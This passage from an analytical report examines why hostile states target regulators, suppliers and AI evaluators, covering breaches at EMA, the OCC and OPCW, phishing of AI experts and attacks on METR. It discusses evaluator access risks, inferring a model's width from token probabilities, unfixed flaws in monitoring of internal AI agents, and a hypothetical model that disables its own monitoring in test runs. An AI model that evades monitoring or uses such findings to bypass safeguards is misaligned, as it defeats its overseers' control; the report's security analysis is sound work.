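The EMA held documents from Moderna as well as from Pfizer and BioNTech, and one break-in exposed both sets. Something similar happened on a larger scale at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US. In April 2025 the OCC (2025) told Congress that an intruder had read executives' and employees' emails, some of which contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances that the OCC used in its examinations. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that the hackers had spied on more than 100 accounts.

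A regulator has comparable information on many banks, including its own doubts about them, though it rarely has everything a bank knows about itself. An attacker who targeted the banks instead would have to break into each one separately and still would not learn which ones worried the examiners. It is unknown whether this attracted the OCC's intruder, and the agency named no attacker in its statements to Congress and the banks.

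### Ten holders of the same secret

Sharing a secret also gives an attacker more places to steal it from. Suppose ten organisations hold the same document and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a breach in any year. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single holder. Over five years, the chance rises to about 92 per cent for the ten organisations and 23 per cent for the single holder.

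The 5 per cent figure is invented, and real holders differ from these ten in several ways. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
|---|---|
| One holder at 5% | 5% |
| Ten independent holders at 5% each | 40% |
| Ten holders at 5% each, with part of the risk from a shared supplier | 28% |
| Nine holders at 2%, one at 32% | 43% |
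| The same ten, after the weakest improves to 2% | 18% |
| The same ten, after the other nine improve to 1% | 38% |

For the third row, suppose that all ten use the same email provider, which has a 2 per cent chance each year of a breach that opens all ten mailboxes. If each holder's total risk stays at 5 per cent, about 3 points come from its own weaknesses, and the calculation is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9694<sup>10</sup>. The result is lower because more of the breaches coincide, and a thief who already has the document gains nothing from a second copy. But if the supplier's 2 per cent comes on top of the original 5, the result is 41 per cent.

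A shared supplier is much more dangerous when the holders have different secrets. The chance of losing all ten sets of files in one year is practically zero if the ten holders are independent, but at least 2 per cent if they share a supplier. The key that Storm-0558 stole opened mailboxes at 22 organisations, including two US government departments that an attacker would otherwise have had to break into separately.

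Partial copies reduce the damage from a breach without making one less likely. If only two of the ten have the whole document and the other eight have one page each, the chance that a single break-in exposes the whole document falls to about 10 per cent. The chance that something leaks is still 40 per cent. The OPCW limits copies in this way. It sends samples to outside laboratories but does not pass their full reports on to member states. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) explains that this is meant to keep the laboratories' identities secret.

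Unequal defences matter most for deciding where to spend money. In the last three rows of the table, the average risk again starts at 5 per cent, but one holder accounts for most of it. Bringing that holder up to the standard of the rest cuts the total risk from 43 per cent to 18, while halving the risk at all nine of the others cuts it only to 38. A developer that has shared a document with a badly protected partner will therefore gain little from further improving its own security.

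### Are regulators' defences weaker?

The OCC's acting head, Rodney Hood, admitted that "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" had contributed to the agency's breach. EU auditors concluded much the same about EU bodies as a group. After the Treasury breach, Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo argued that outside suppliers to the financial sector often do not have to meet the same standards as banks, The Record reported. He was asking Congress for more power over those suppliers at the time, but the BeyondTrust theft supports his point.

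Three of the American victims also learned of the intrusion from a supplier. Microsoft alerted the Commerce Department, BeyondTrust alerted the Treasury, and Microsoft noticed unusual activity in the OCC's mailboxes, according to the OCC's (2025) letter to bank chiefs. The State Department detected the intrusion itself, using an alert that its security team had written to flag unusual access to mailboxes. This alert, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", brought the whole 2023 campaign to light. It relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence.

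This evidence doesn't show that the companies are safer. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the 2023 intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, did not notice the theft of its key and still could not explain it nine months after the discovery. A fair test would compare how often the same attackers succeed against regulators and against the companies they regulate, but nobody has published such figures.

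The OPCW case may even count against the idea of weak defences. In April 2018 four officers of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports and left a hired car in a hotel car park beside the organisation's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in the boot for breaking into wifi networks. The equipment was running when Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation on 13 April and escorted the officers out of the country, according to the defence ministry's statement in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). The ministry said the officers were still preparing to hack into the OPCW's network, so they probably took nothing from it.

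In its indictment of seven GRU officers, including these four, the US Department of Justice alleged that such teams travelled when phishing had failed to get a login, or when the stolen logins did not give enough access. If that was the reason for the trip to The Hague, the OPCW's defences against remote attack had worked. Russia risked exposing four officers, which suggests that it wanted the organisation's information badly and had not chosen the OPCW as an easy way to get it.

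The officers planned to go on to Spiez in Switzerland, where an OPCW-accredited laboratory was analysing chemical agents. One was the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, in Salisbury, England, that March. Swiss intelligence confirmed that it had helped stop the operation, according to Swissinfo's *Russian agents ‘tried to spy on Swiss chemicals lab’*. Russia rejected the American charges as groundless, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Charged With OPCW Hacking Attempt*, and the case has not been tested in court.

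The itinerary shows a weakness in the 40 per cent calculation, which treats breaches at different holders as independent. A state that wants a particular secret can try each holder in turn, with the same people and equipment.

### Trusted names and trusted connections

Attackers also used the Spiez laboratory's name. The Local, citing a Swiss newspaper, reported that hackers posed as the organisers of the laboratory's upcoming conference on chemical weapons and sent a Word document to the invited experts. The hackers were said to belong to Sandworm, a group tied to the Russian government. They used a fake email address, so they could exploit the experts' trust in the laboratory without breaking into it. The Haier emails to the cold chain worked in the same way. Attackers can use an organisation's name to attack somebody else even if its own security is excellent, and these cases do not explain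 why anyone would break into the organisation itself.

Attackers target suppliers for their connections to other organizations. BeyondTrust's key mattered because the Treasury let the company's software control its computers remotely. The security industry links Storm-0558 to a similar attack in 2011, when hackers stole from the American company RSA the secrets behind login codes used by tens of millions of people. Microsoft also believes that the group entered its corporate network in 2021 through an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a small company Microsoft had bought in 2020. The engineer's laptop was already compromised when Microsoft gave them a corporate login. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the signing key, but the review board says the company has produced no specific evidence for that.

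For suppliers, this is the best supported of the five reasons, because the Treasury and the review board have documented how the attackers used the stolen keys. It applies less well to regulators, whose systems usually receive information from companies but don't control the companies' machines.

### Discrediting the inspector

On 14 April 2018, the day after the Dutch stopped the operation in The Hague, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, announced that Moscow had confidential results from Spiez. He said they showed a different nerve agent, BZ, in the Salisbury samples, and that NATO countries had possessed it while Russia never had. Corder (2018), in *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*, reports that the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, rejected this. He said a chemical used to make BZ had been in a control sample unrelated to Salisbury, which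 the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared to check the quality of the outside laboratories' work.

Lavrov's claim contained a true detail that meant something else in context, as did the EMA email about RNA integrity when read without the one that followed. Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, Peter Wilson, concluded that the Russians were either hacking the laboratories or making things up. But Moscow could also have read about the chemical in the OPCW's report, which included the control sample and went to all member states. Given the OPCW's policy of protecting the laboratories, the report should not have identified Spiez, so Moscow must have learned or guessed the name some other way. The officers caught in The Hague had not yet been to Spiez.

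The episode shows why a government might want an inspector's files even when it already has the conclusion. Lavrov only had to make the laboratories look unreliable, not prove that someone else had poisoned Skripal, and Üzümcü spent part of a council meeting defending them. The GRU officers who published athletes' medical records had a similar reason to attack the anti-doping agencies, which had exposed Russia's doping programme. According to the Dutch ministry, one of the four men in The Hague had also been active in Malaysia against the investigation into the downing of flight MH17.

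Discrediting the regulator does not fit as a motive in the American cases. There is no sign that anyone has published the Commerce, Treasury or OCC files, and a spy who hopes to keep reading a regulator's email has good reason to hide that access. An attacker must therefore choose, to some extent, between discrediting a regulator and spying on it.

A regulator can lose trust without a leak, though. After the OCC breach, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending it information electronically, Robertson and colleagues found. Citi changed nothing because it did not usually email such material, a source told Banking Dive. Many banks learned of the breach only from press reports in April, according to S&P Global, although the OCC had given public notice of an incident in February. The slow communication seems to have annoyed them as much as the theft. This loss of trust made the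 OCC's job harder, though nobody has suggested that the intruder intended it.

### Do attackers really prefer indirect targets?

The five reasons explain why someone might attack a regulator or supplier, but they do not show that attackers prefer these organisations to developers. The same US Department of Justice indictment also describes GRU officers sending phishing emails to employees of Westinghouse, which builds nuclear reactors. Investigators connect Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. In 2020, governments and Microsoft warned of Russian and North Korean attacks on vaccine developers. A well-funded intelligence service can attack a company, its regulator and its suppliers, and use whichever attack succeeds.

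Ransomware gangs probably hit some of the vaccine suppliers by chance. Even the Treasury attackers' intentions are uncertain. The BeyondTrust theft also affected law firms and non-governmental organisations. Fortune's sources thought the hackers had taken whatever was on the hard drives they could reach, with less stealth than in other Chinese operations. Two weeks later, the Treasury report that Bloomberg had seen described an apparent focus on sanctions, intelligence and international affairs. Both accounts may be right, if the hackers found the Treasury among BeyondTrust's customers and then picked the most interesting offices.

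The known cases are not a representative sample. The 2023 email theft might have gone undetected for much longer if the State Department had bought the cheaper licence. The Dutch government waited almost six months to disclose the operation in The Hague, and said then that such disclosures are rare. American agencies must tell Congress about a major breach, and the Treasury's policy is to treat any intrusion by an advanced persistent threat as major. Private companies often have no such duty, so regulators could make up most of the public cases of espionage even if spies broke into companies just as often.

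## What do AI evaluators and government testing bodies hold that a hostile state might want?

AI evaluators and government testing bodies may have logins to unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, though they rarely hold copies of the models themselves. They may also have confidential results and candid emails about whether a developer is being careful. Some handle the secrets of several competing developers, as EMA handled those of Moderna and Pfizer. Their access is also growing. Since October 2026, six people from one evaluator have worked inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with access close to an employee's.

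### Who tests the models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London security think tank. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. The US government refocused CAISI on national security in 2025, and the center now also checks rival countries' AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour.

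It is harder to establish exactly what the two bodies receive. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company was one of the first to enter voluntary agreements of this kind. In a survey answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK institutes among its testers. It added that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model, and those assessors probably included the two institutes.

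There is firmer evidence that AISI tests models without their usual safeguards. In an account of two testing accidents, OpenAI (2026) said AISI had disabled the model's "cyber classifiers", filters that detect hacking requests, to measure what the model could really do. The same July 2026 test included models from another developer.

Private evaluators tend to specialise. METR, an American non-profit, measures how much substantial work a model can do on its own. Irregular tests hacking skills, and SecureBio tests knowledge of dangerous biology. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists contributions to 18 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models: 13 for OpenAI, three for Anthropic, and one each for Google DeepMind and Meta.

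These tests are often short. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. It found little misbehaviour, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because the time was so short. Apollo and AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

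METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long pilot in which four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each gave the non-profit access to their most capable unreleased models and let it read the models' raw reasoning.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using the model internally. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, which an outsider cannot test by asking the model questions.

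Anthropic has gone furthest in meeting this demand. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six use company equipment and workspace.

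The consulting firm Accenture is also preparing to evaluate Anthropic's models, mainly through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to employees. No standards yet exist for what information they should have. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, so the number of people with inside knowledge could grow quickly.

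OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are Apollo, METR, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside them). Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.

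OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The restrictions may weaken the assessments, but they also reduce what a spy could steal from the assessors.

More outsiders will soon hold AI companies' secrets. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It may add fewer than six new holders of secrets, because some companies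 may count evaluators they already use. Anthropic presented its work with METR partly as a way to keep an earlier version of the same promise.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access into three levels, which RUSI also uses.

At the first level, called black-box access, the evaluator sends the model questions, reads its answers, and gets only basic documentation. Most outside testing has worked this way. Even this access can be sensitive, because the evaluator may be questioning a model that nobody else can use. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving testers early versions and versions with fewer safeguards. Some experts used a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests.

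Evaluators with grey-box access, the second level, see part of the model's internal workings. They may see the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a fragment of text), and they may be able to train the model further on their own data. They also receive more detail about how the developer trained the model and made it safe.

These probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. At each step, a model might score 100,000 possible tokens, but it calculates all the scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, whose length is called the model's width. If the width is 5,000, then every set of 100,000 scores is a combination of the same 5,000 basic patterns. Someone who collects 6,000 sets can calculate how many independent patterns they contain, and so find the width. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used such probabilities to uncover details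 of this kind. These would help a rival estimate how large the model is, but not rebuild it.

White-box access, the third level, includes the weights, the training data, and internal documents about the model's design and security. An evaluator allowed to inspect the weights may not have a copy, because the developer can keep them on its own machines. If an intruder copied the weights, the developer could no longer cut off access to the model or see how the intruder used it.

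The levels combine access to the model with information about it, and an evaluator can have one without the other. METR's team at Anthropic may learn a great deal about training without obtaining the weights, since even an AI company's own staff cannot normally download them.

The information evaluators see can be valuable by itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are unusually direct evidence that an evaluator has seen something a rival would want, at least in the developer's opinion.

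### RUSI's seven risks

The RUSI paper, published in May 2026, sorts the dangers of giving evaluators access into seven categories.

| Category | What it means for an evaluator |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or uses the evaluator's login to collect enough answers to train an imitation |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model |
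| Model manipulation | Someone uses the evaluator's permission to change a model, and plants a hidden flaw |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone uses the evaluator's access or findings to get round the safeguards |
| Accidental exposure | A member of staff publishes, sends or stores confidential material carelessly |
| Credential compromise | An attacker steals the evaluator's login |
| Access persistence | A login still works after the test is over, and an attacker uses it |

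Hurel and colleagues treat "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other seven risks. They also rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. Permission to change a model is the most dangerous overall. Questioning a model contributes a lot to safety bypass and moderately to model theft. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access, not that an attack is likely.

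The RUSI paper rates evaluation data and results among the lowest-risk types of access overall, although it gives them a high rating for accidental exposure. The low overall rating makes sense if the main worry is that someone will copy or misuse a model. But in an operation like the one against EMA, the attacker would probably start with a stolen login, which the paper covers, and then use emails and unfinished results to discredit the evaluator, which none of its seven categories covers. For that purpose, material that RUSI considers fairly low-risk could be the most useful material the evaluator holds.

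The ratings also rest on limited evidence. RUSI consulted 39 experts, mainly in three online workshops between October and December 2025, and combined their views with published research. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative" and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. Most of their examples come from outside AI evaluation, such as the theft of login tokens from a chatbot supplier. The paper therefore shows which threats worry informed people, but not how often they occur.

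Google supported the project, and the paper's acknowledgements include Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo. It helps that both a developer and an evaluator took part, because developers have reasons to want tight limits on access and evaluators have reasons to want loose ones, but neither is a neutral judge of the risks.

RUSI also left "government regulators or law enforcement" out of its scope and considered only evaluation companies and independent researchers, so its ratings may not apply to AISI or CAISI. A government body may have better security and help from intelligence agencies, but it is also a more obvious target for a foreign state.

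### What testers hold without the weights

Public documents confirm some of what testers hold. The rest is an inference from the work they do.

| What testers may hold | Documented or inferred? |
|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Documented by METR and OpenAI |
| Access to models with fewer safeguards | Documented by OpenAI, and for AISI and Irregular by OpenAI |
| Results about dangerous capabilities | Documented by Apollo Research and OpenAI |
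| Information about training and computing power | Documented in general terms by Anthropic; the details are secret |
| Failures in safeguards that the developer has not fixed | Evaluators have found such failures; how long they stay unfixed is inferred |
| Private test sets | Evaluators write their own tests; how many they keep secret, and where, is inferred |
| Staff emails and drafts | Inferred |

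An intruder with an evaluator's login to an unreleased, helpful-only model could ask it for help with a cyberattack. The developer might notice, and the login might expire within days, so this would be a poor way to get lasting use of a model. The login would be more valuable if the model were much better at hacking than anything the intruder already had.

Confidential test results would help a state wanting to know what its rivals' models can do. Developers publish summaries in their system cards, but testers may also have the exact questions, the full answers and the methods that worked. OpenAI's published sample contract terms treat unreleased models' answers, and the tester's own findings from them, as confidential. If the full record shows how to get dangerous information out of a model, it could still be useful to an attacker after the model is released.

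Information about unfixed failures is a more urgent concern. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's blog. Until Anthropic fixed them, an attacker could have used METR's notes to get past that monitoring. The same could be true of notes from Apollo's work at OpenAI, which includes checking whether monitors would detect a model's reasoning about undermining its controls.

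Test sets matter because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass. CAISI examines models from countries that the US government considers adversaries, and those governments have an obvious interest in knowing what it will look for. There is some evidence that private evaluators keep tests secret too. OpenAI offers "zero-data retention where needed", which normally means that it does not store what a user sends. A tester would have little need for that if the questions were public.

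Evaluators' staff emails probably include early alarms that turned out to be mistakes, arguments with developers about wording, and doubts about whether a test was long enough, though no public document describes their contents. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its summary devotes one sentence to the finding and gives no reason there. A journalist or a hostile state would be much more interested in the discussion behind such a decision.

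Evaluators who work for several developers also remember what they learn, and Charnock and colleagues warn that they could pass it on unintentionally. A spy could obtain this knowledge by recruiting or befriending a member of staff, without breaking into a computer.

### How similar is this to EMA?

| | EMA in late 2020 | AI evaluators and testing bodies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential findings | Objections and questions about the vaccine | Test results, safeguard failures, redacted evidence |
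| Authority | An official body whose recommendation led to approval | Some official bodies, some private groups with expert reputations |
| Several companies' secrets | Yes, including Moderna's and Pfizer-BioNTech's | Yes, at METR, Apollo and probably the government bodies |
| Product secrets | Detailed manufacturing data | Some training information, but rarely the weights |
| Where the secrets were | On EMA's own systems | Often on the developer's systems, which the evaluator uses remotely or on site |
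| Power over release | The vaccine could not go on sale in the EU without authorisation | None: most evaluators can only advise or publish |
| Time with the product | Eleven weeks of rolling review | From a few days to several months |

The closest match to what vaccine regulators held is the confidential evidence behind a judgement that the public has to take on trust. Outsiders could not see all the evidence about RNA integrity when EMA recommended a vaccine, and readers cannot see most of the evidence behind METR's published judgements about Anthropic. METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something, and whether METR's findings depend on it. Readers can then know that material is missing, but a leaker can still claim to know what it says.

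The largest practical difference between vaccine regulators and AI evaluators is where the secrets are kept. An intruder at EMA could download Pfizer's documents from the agency itself. An intruder at an evaluator that only queries a model remotely would find transcripts, notes and perhaps a login, but no model to download. Evaluators embedded with a developer learn more, but they do more of their work on the developer's equipment, so less of what they learn needs to reach their own organisation's servers. The risk of theft from that organisation then depends largely on where its staff keep their notes and draft their reports.

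Evaluators have no power over releases, which makes them less attractive to some attackers. A government that wanted to delay or speed up a model's release could not do so by pressuring METR, because the developer decides. EU law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to have them evaluated for serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators enough access, but neither gives evaluators the power to block a release.

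Discrediting a private evaluator could do it serious damage, because it has no influence except through its reputation. EMA kept its legal role whatever people thought of the leaked emails, but a private evaluator would have no such role to sustain its influence if developers stopped sharing secrets with it or the public stopped believing its reports. The damage to AI testing as a whole would be smaller, because other evaluators could take over some of the work, whereas the EU has only one EMA.

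### A hypothetical leak

In this invented example, an evaluator spends a week testing an unreleased model. On Monday a researcher emails a colleague that the model switched off its own monitoring in 12 of 40 runs, and that the developer "can't release this". On Wednesday the colleague replies that the test's instructions had accidentally told the model to do so. They correct the test and repeat it on Thursday, and the model switches off the monitoring in 3 of 40 runs. The developer asks the evaluator to leave the figures out of its report because they would reveal how the monitoring works. On Friday the evaluator publishes a warning that the model sometimes interferes with monitoring.

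Someone who stole these emails could use them, unaltered, to tell two false stories. Monday's email, followed by the developer's request to leave out the figures, would make it look as if the evaluator had found the model dangerous and helped to hide the danger. Wednesday's email, placed beside Friday's warning, would suggest that the evaluator knew its test was faulty and condemned the model anyway. A hostile state could choose whichever story suited it, or send each one to a different audience.

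The evaluator could refute both stories by publishing Thursday's results, but those results come from an unreleased model. Under contract terms like the ones OpenAI published, the evaluator would need written permission to publish them from the developer, the company it is accused of covering up for.

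## Have AI evaluators or suppliers been attacked?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public, confirmed case of a state breaking into an AI evaluator or government testing body, or phishing its staff. No one is known to have published an evaluator's stolen documents. The nearest cases are two attacks on METR in 2026, apparently by criminals, and several phishing campaigns by suspected Chinese spies against AI policy experts, OpenAI employees, chip companies and chip industry analysts.

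### Two attacks on METR

METR (2026) disclosed both attacks at the end of August. In the first, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented cloud computer and controlling them through a web page that was supposed to require a Google login. The page was "vibe-coded" (an AI had written most of the code), and a flaw in it silently turned off the login check, so anyone on the internet could open the page for several days.

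METR suspects the attacker found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for AI-related words. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, a secret code that lets a program use a company's models and identifies the account to charge. Over three weeks in March, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of model time.

The theft took METR so long to notice because the thief's use of the key looked much like METR's normal work. METR's tests use models heavily, and unreleased models often produce strange, meaningless error messages. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to show the extra use, and the key had no spending limit. The key worked only for models that were already public, and the researcher had no access to confidential material. The thief may not have been targeting METR in particular.

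The second attack was aimed at METR itself. In early May someone warned the organisation that hackers were targeting it. According to METR, the hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. They used AI agents to search its public websites for weaknesses, tried lists of passwords on its login services and sent phishing messages to its staff. METR turned off nearly all its public services, and its staff's access to sensitive data, while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

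Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed some of its own data. A bug in the website where it publishes test transcripts let visitors query unpublished results. The database was supposed to cover only public models, but it also contained some output from models METR counts as sensitive, such as those that are unreleased or have their safeguards switched off. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had probed the same part of the site in passing.

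METR believes that the attackers did not find the bug and that nobody obtained sensitive information in either attack. This is credible because outside security consultants helped with the investigation, and an attacker would have had to discover the bug, pick out the sensitive transcripts and download them without triggering a single error message. But METR has since extended its logs of database queries, which suggests that the earlier logs had gaps. In 2020, EMA apparently also lacked full records of who had opened what.

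The attackers' motive is less certain, because METR did not publish the evidence behind the warning. Even if the attackers were criminals, they could have sold their access to a state.

### Invitations from people the victims knew of

The best evidence that a state wants information from the people around AI policy is a phishing campaign that the email security company Proofpoint disclosed on 1 October 2026. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes the campaign to a "China-aligned" group that the company calls TA419.

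*China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that from 8 July the attackers sent emails posing as Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House science office, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. They invited people to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to help with a Senate committee's report on AI export controls. The first message was harmless, and only people who replied received a link to a fake login page for Microsoft's file storage service.

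The page immediately sent Microsoft everything the victim typed, including the two-step verification code. Microsoft then opened a real session, which the attackers took over. Proofpoint recommended passkeys, a form of login that works only on the genuine website.

AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the hackers targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, who worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Proofpoint did not name them, but Reuters identified one, Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre on media and technology. Engler thought the email supposedly from Parker felt "slightly, nebulously off" and asked others in the field about it. Parker knew of one other person who had received such a message. Neither AsiaOne nor Mascellino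 identifies anyone whose login the hackers stole.

Reuters's reporting confirms that the emails existed, but not who sent them. Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, its servers and its choice of targets, which matches the interests of Chinese intelligence. The choice of targets is the weakest evidence, since other governments also want to know what Washington plans for AI. Parker found Chinese involvement plausible but offered no separate evidence. The Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied that it spies online.

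Proofpoint concluded that the targets suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". De Volkskrant's sources similarly said that the Russian intruders at EMA cared more about which countries were buying the vaccine than about how it worked.

An earlier email in the same campaign is more relevant to evaluators. In February 2026, Mascellino reports, the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee to contact a think-tank analyst who worked on AI policy. An attacker could try the same on staff at METR, Apollo or the UK's AISI, who have good reason to open such a message.

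### The 2024 emails to OpenAI

Chinese-speaking hackers had already tried a more direct attack in May 2024, when they emailed fewer than ten people. All the recipients appeared to have a direct connection with one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint's *Security Brief* did not name. The brief described the campaign's targets more widely, as American organisations involved in AI, "including those in academia, private industry, and government service", which seems broad enough to include evaluators.

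The target in Proofpoint's report was almost certainly OpenAI. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (October 2024) describes emails sent to some of the company's employees in May 2024. The attachment had the same name as the one in Proofpoint's report, "some problems.zip". The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed technical help. If the recipient opened the file, they saw a list of error messages while a program called SugarGh0st installed itself in the background. The program could take screenshots, copy files and run the attackers' commands.

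OpenAI learned about the emails from an outside source and contacted the employees. It found that its filters had stopped the messages before they reached work inboxes. But the attackers had also written to personal addresses, which OpenAI's filters would not have protected.

The investigation led to ChatGPT accounts that used the same servers as the attackers, so the hackers were apparently using ChatGPT while they tried to break into OpenAI. The accounts' users had asked about flaws in common software, topics that would interest government employees, and attachment names that email filters would not block. OpenAI banned the accounts and concluded that its models had given the users nothing they could not have found elsewhere.

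Some evidence suggested that the attackers spoke Chinese. SugarGh0st is a version of an older program that Chinese-speaking hackers often use, and earlier campaigns contained traces of the Chinese language. Proofpoint had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution and could not confidently tie the campaign to a particular state's aims. OpenAI wrote of a "suspected China-based adversary", but it relied partly on an unnamed source's assessment, and the picture of the email in its report came from Proofpoint, so the two reports may largely reflect one investigation.

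Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May on American plans to restrict China's access to AI. The malicious file first appeared that day, so the report can hardly have prompted the attack, but the attackers could have known about the plans beforehand. Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI.

This attack on a developer is evidence that spies are interested in AI companies, and some evidence against the idea that they prefer to reach those companies through third parties.

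### Chip companies and the analysts who follow them

Spies took an indirect route in several campaigns against the chip industry of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* attributes the campaigns to three Chinese state-sponsored groups, active between March and June 2025. The groups targeted companies that designed, made or tested chips, and those companies' suppliers of equipment and services.

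One group posed as a graduate student looking for a job and wrote to recruiters from Taiwanese university accounts that it had probably hijacked. Another sent false warnings about account security that led to a fake login page. A third posed as an investment firm and proposed to collaborate with analysts at several large investment banks who specialised in Taiwanese chip and technology companies.

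An analyst who covers an industry talks to many of its companies and may hold notes, forecasts and contacts from all of them. In this way, analysts resemble a regulator such as EMA or an evaluator that works for several developers. Proofpoint considered espionage the most likely motive and linked it to China's wish to depend less on foreign chips, but it did not say what the attackers hoped to find in the analysts' files.

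At least some of the malware ran. Proofpoint saw people type commands to infected machines, with spelling mistakes, and install a remote-control program on those that interested them. Proofpoint did not identify any victims or describe stolen documents.

The attribution to China rests on several technical details, including a security certificate that Chinese state-backed hackers had used with their own malware. However, Proofpoint could not tell whether the groups shared the malware or only the way they set up servers. Several of the servers had names associated with a Russian hosting company, but this is no better evidence of the attackers' nationality than the Russian forum was in the EMA case.

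OpenAI's later report *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of the group that had written to the analysts. At least one user had registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The users wrote in Chinese and asked for polite emails from invented academics and conference organisers, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. Their targets included American universities and think tanks, which is consistent with campaigns that Proofpoint had seen in June.

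OpenAI's account supports Proofpoint's more strongly than a second report on the same emails would, because OpenAI could see requests that do not appear in any email. OpenAI did not name a Chinese agency, and wrote only that the activity was consistent with the needs of Chinese intelligence.

None of this proves an interest in AI testing, because chips have many uses and Chinese groups had targeted the chip industry for years. Proofpoint reported a sharp rise in this targeting from March 2025, but it sees only part of the world's email, so some of the rise could reflect which email it was monitoring.

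### A supplier's customer data

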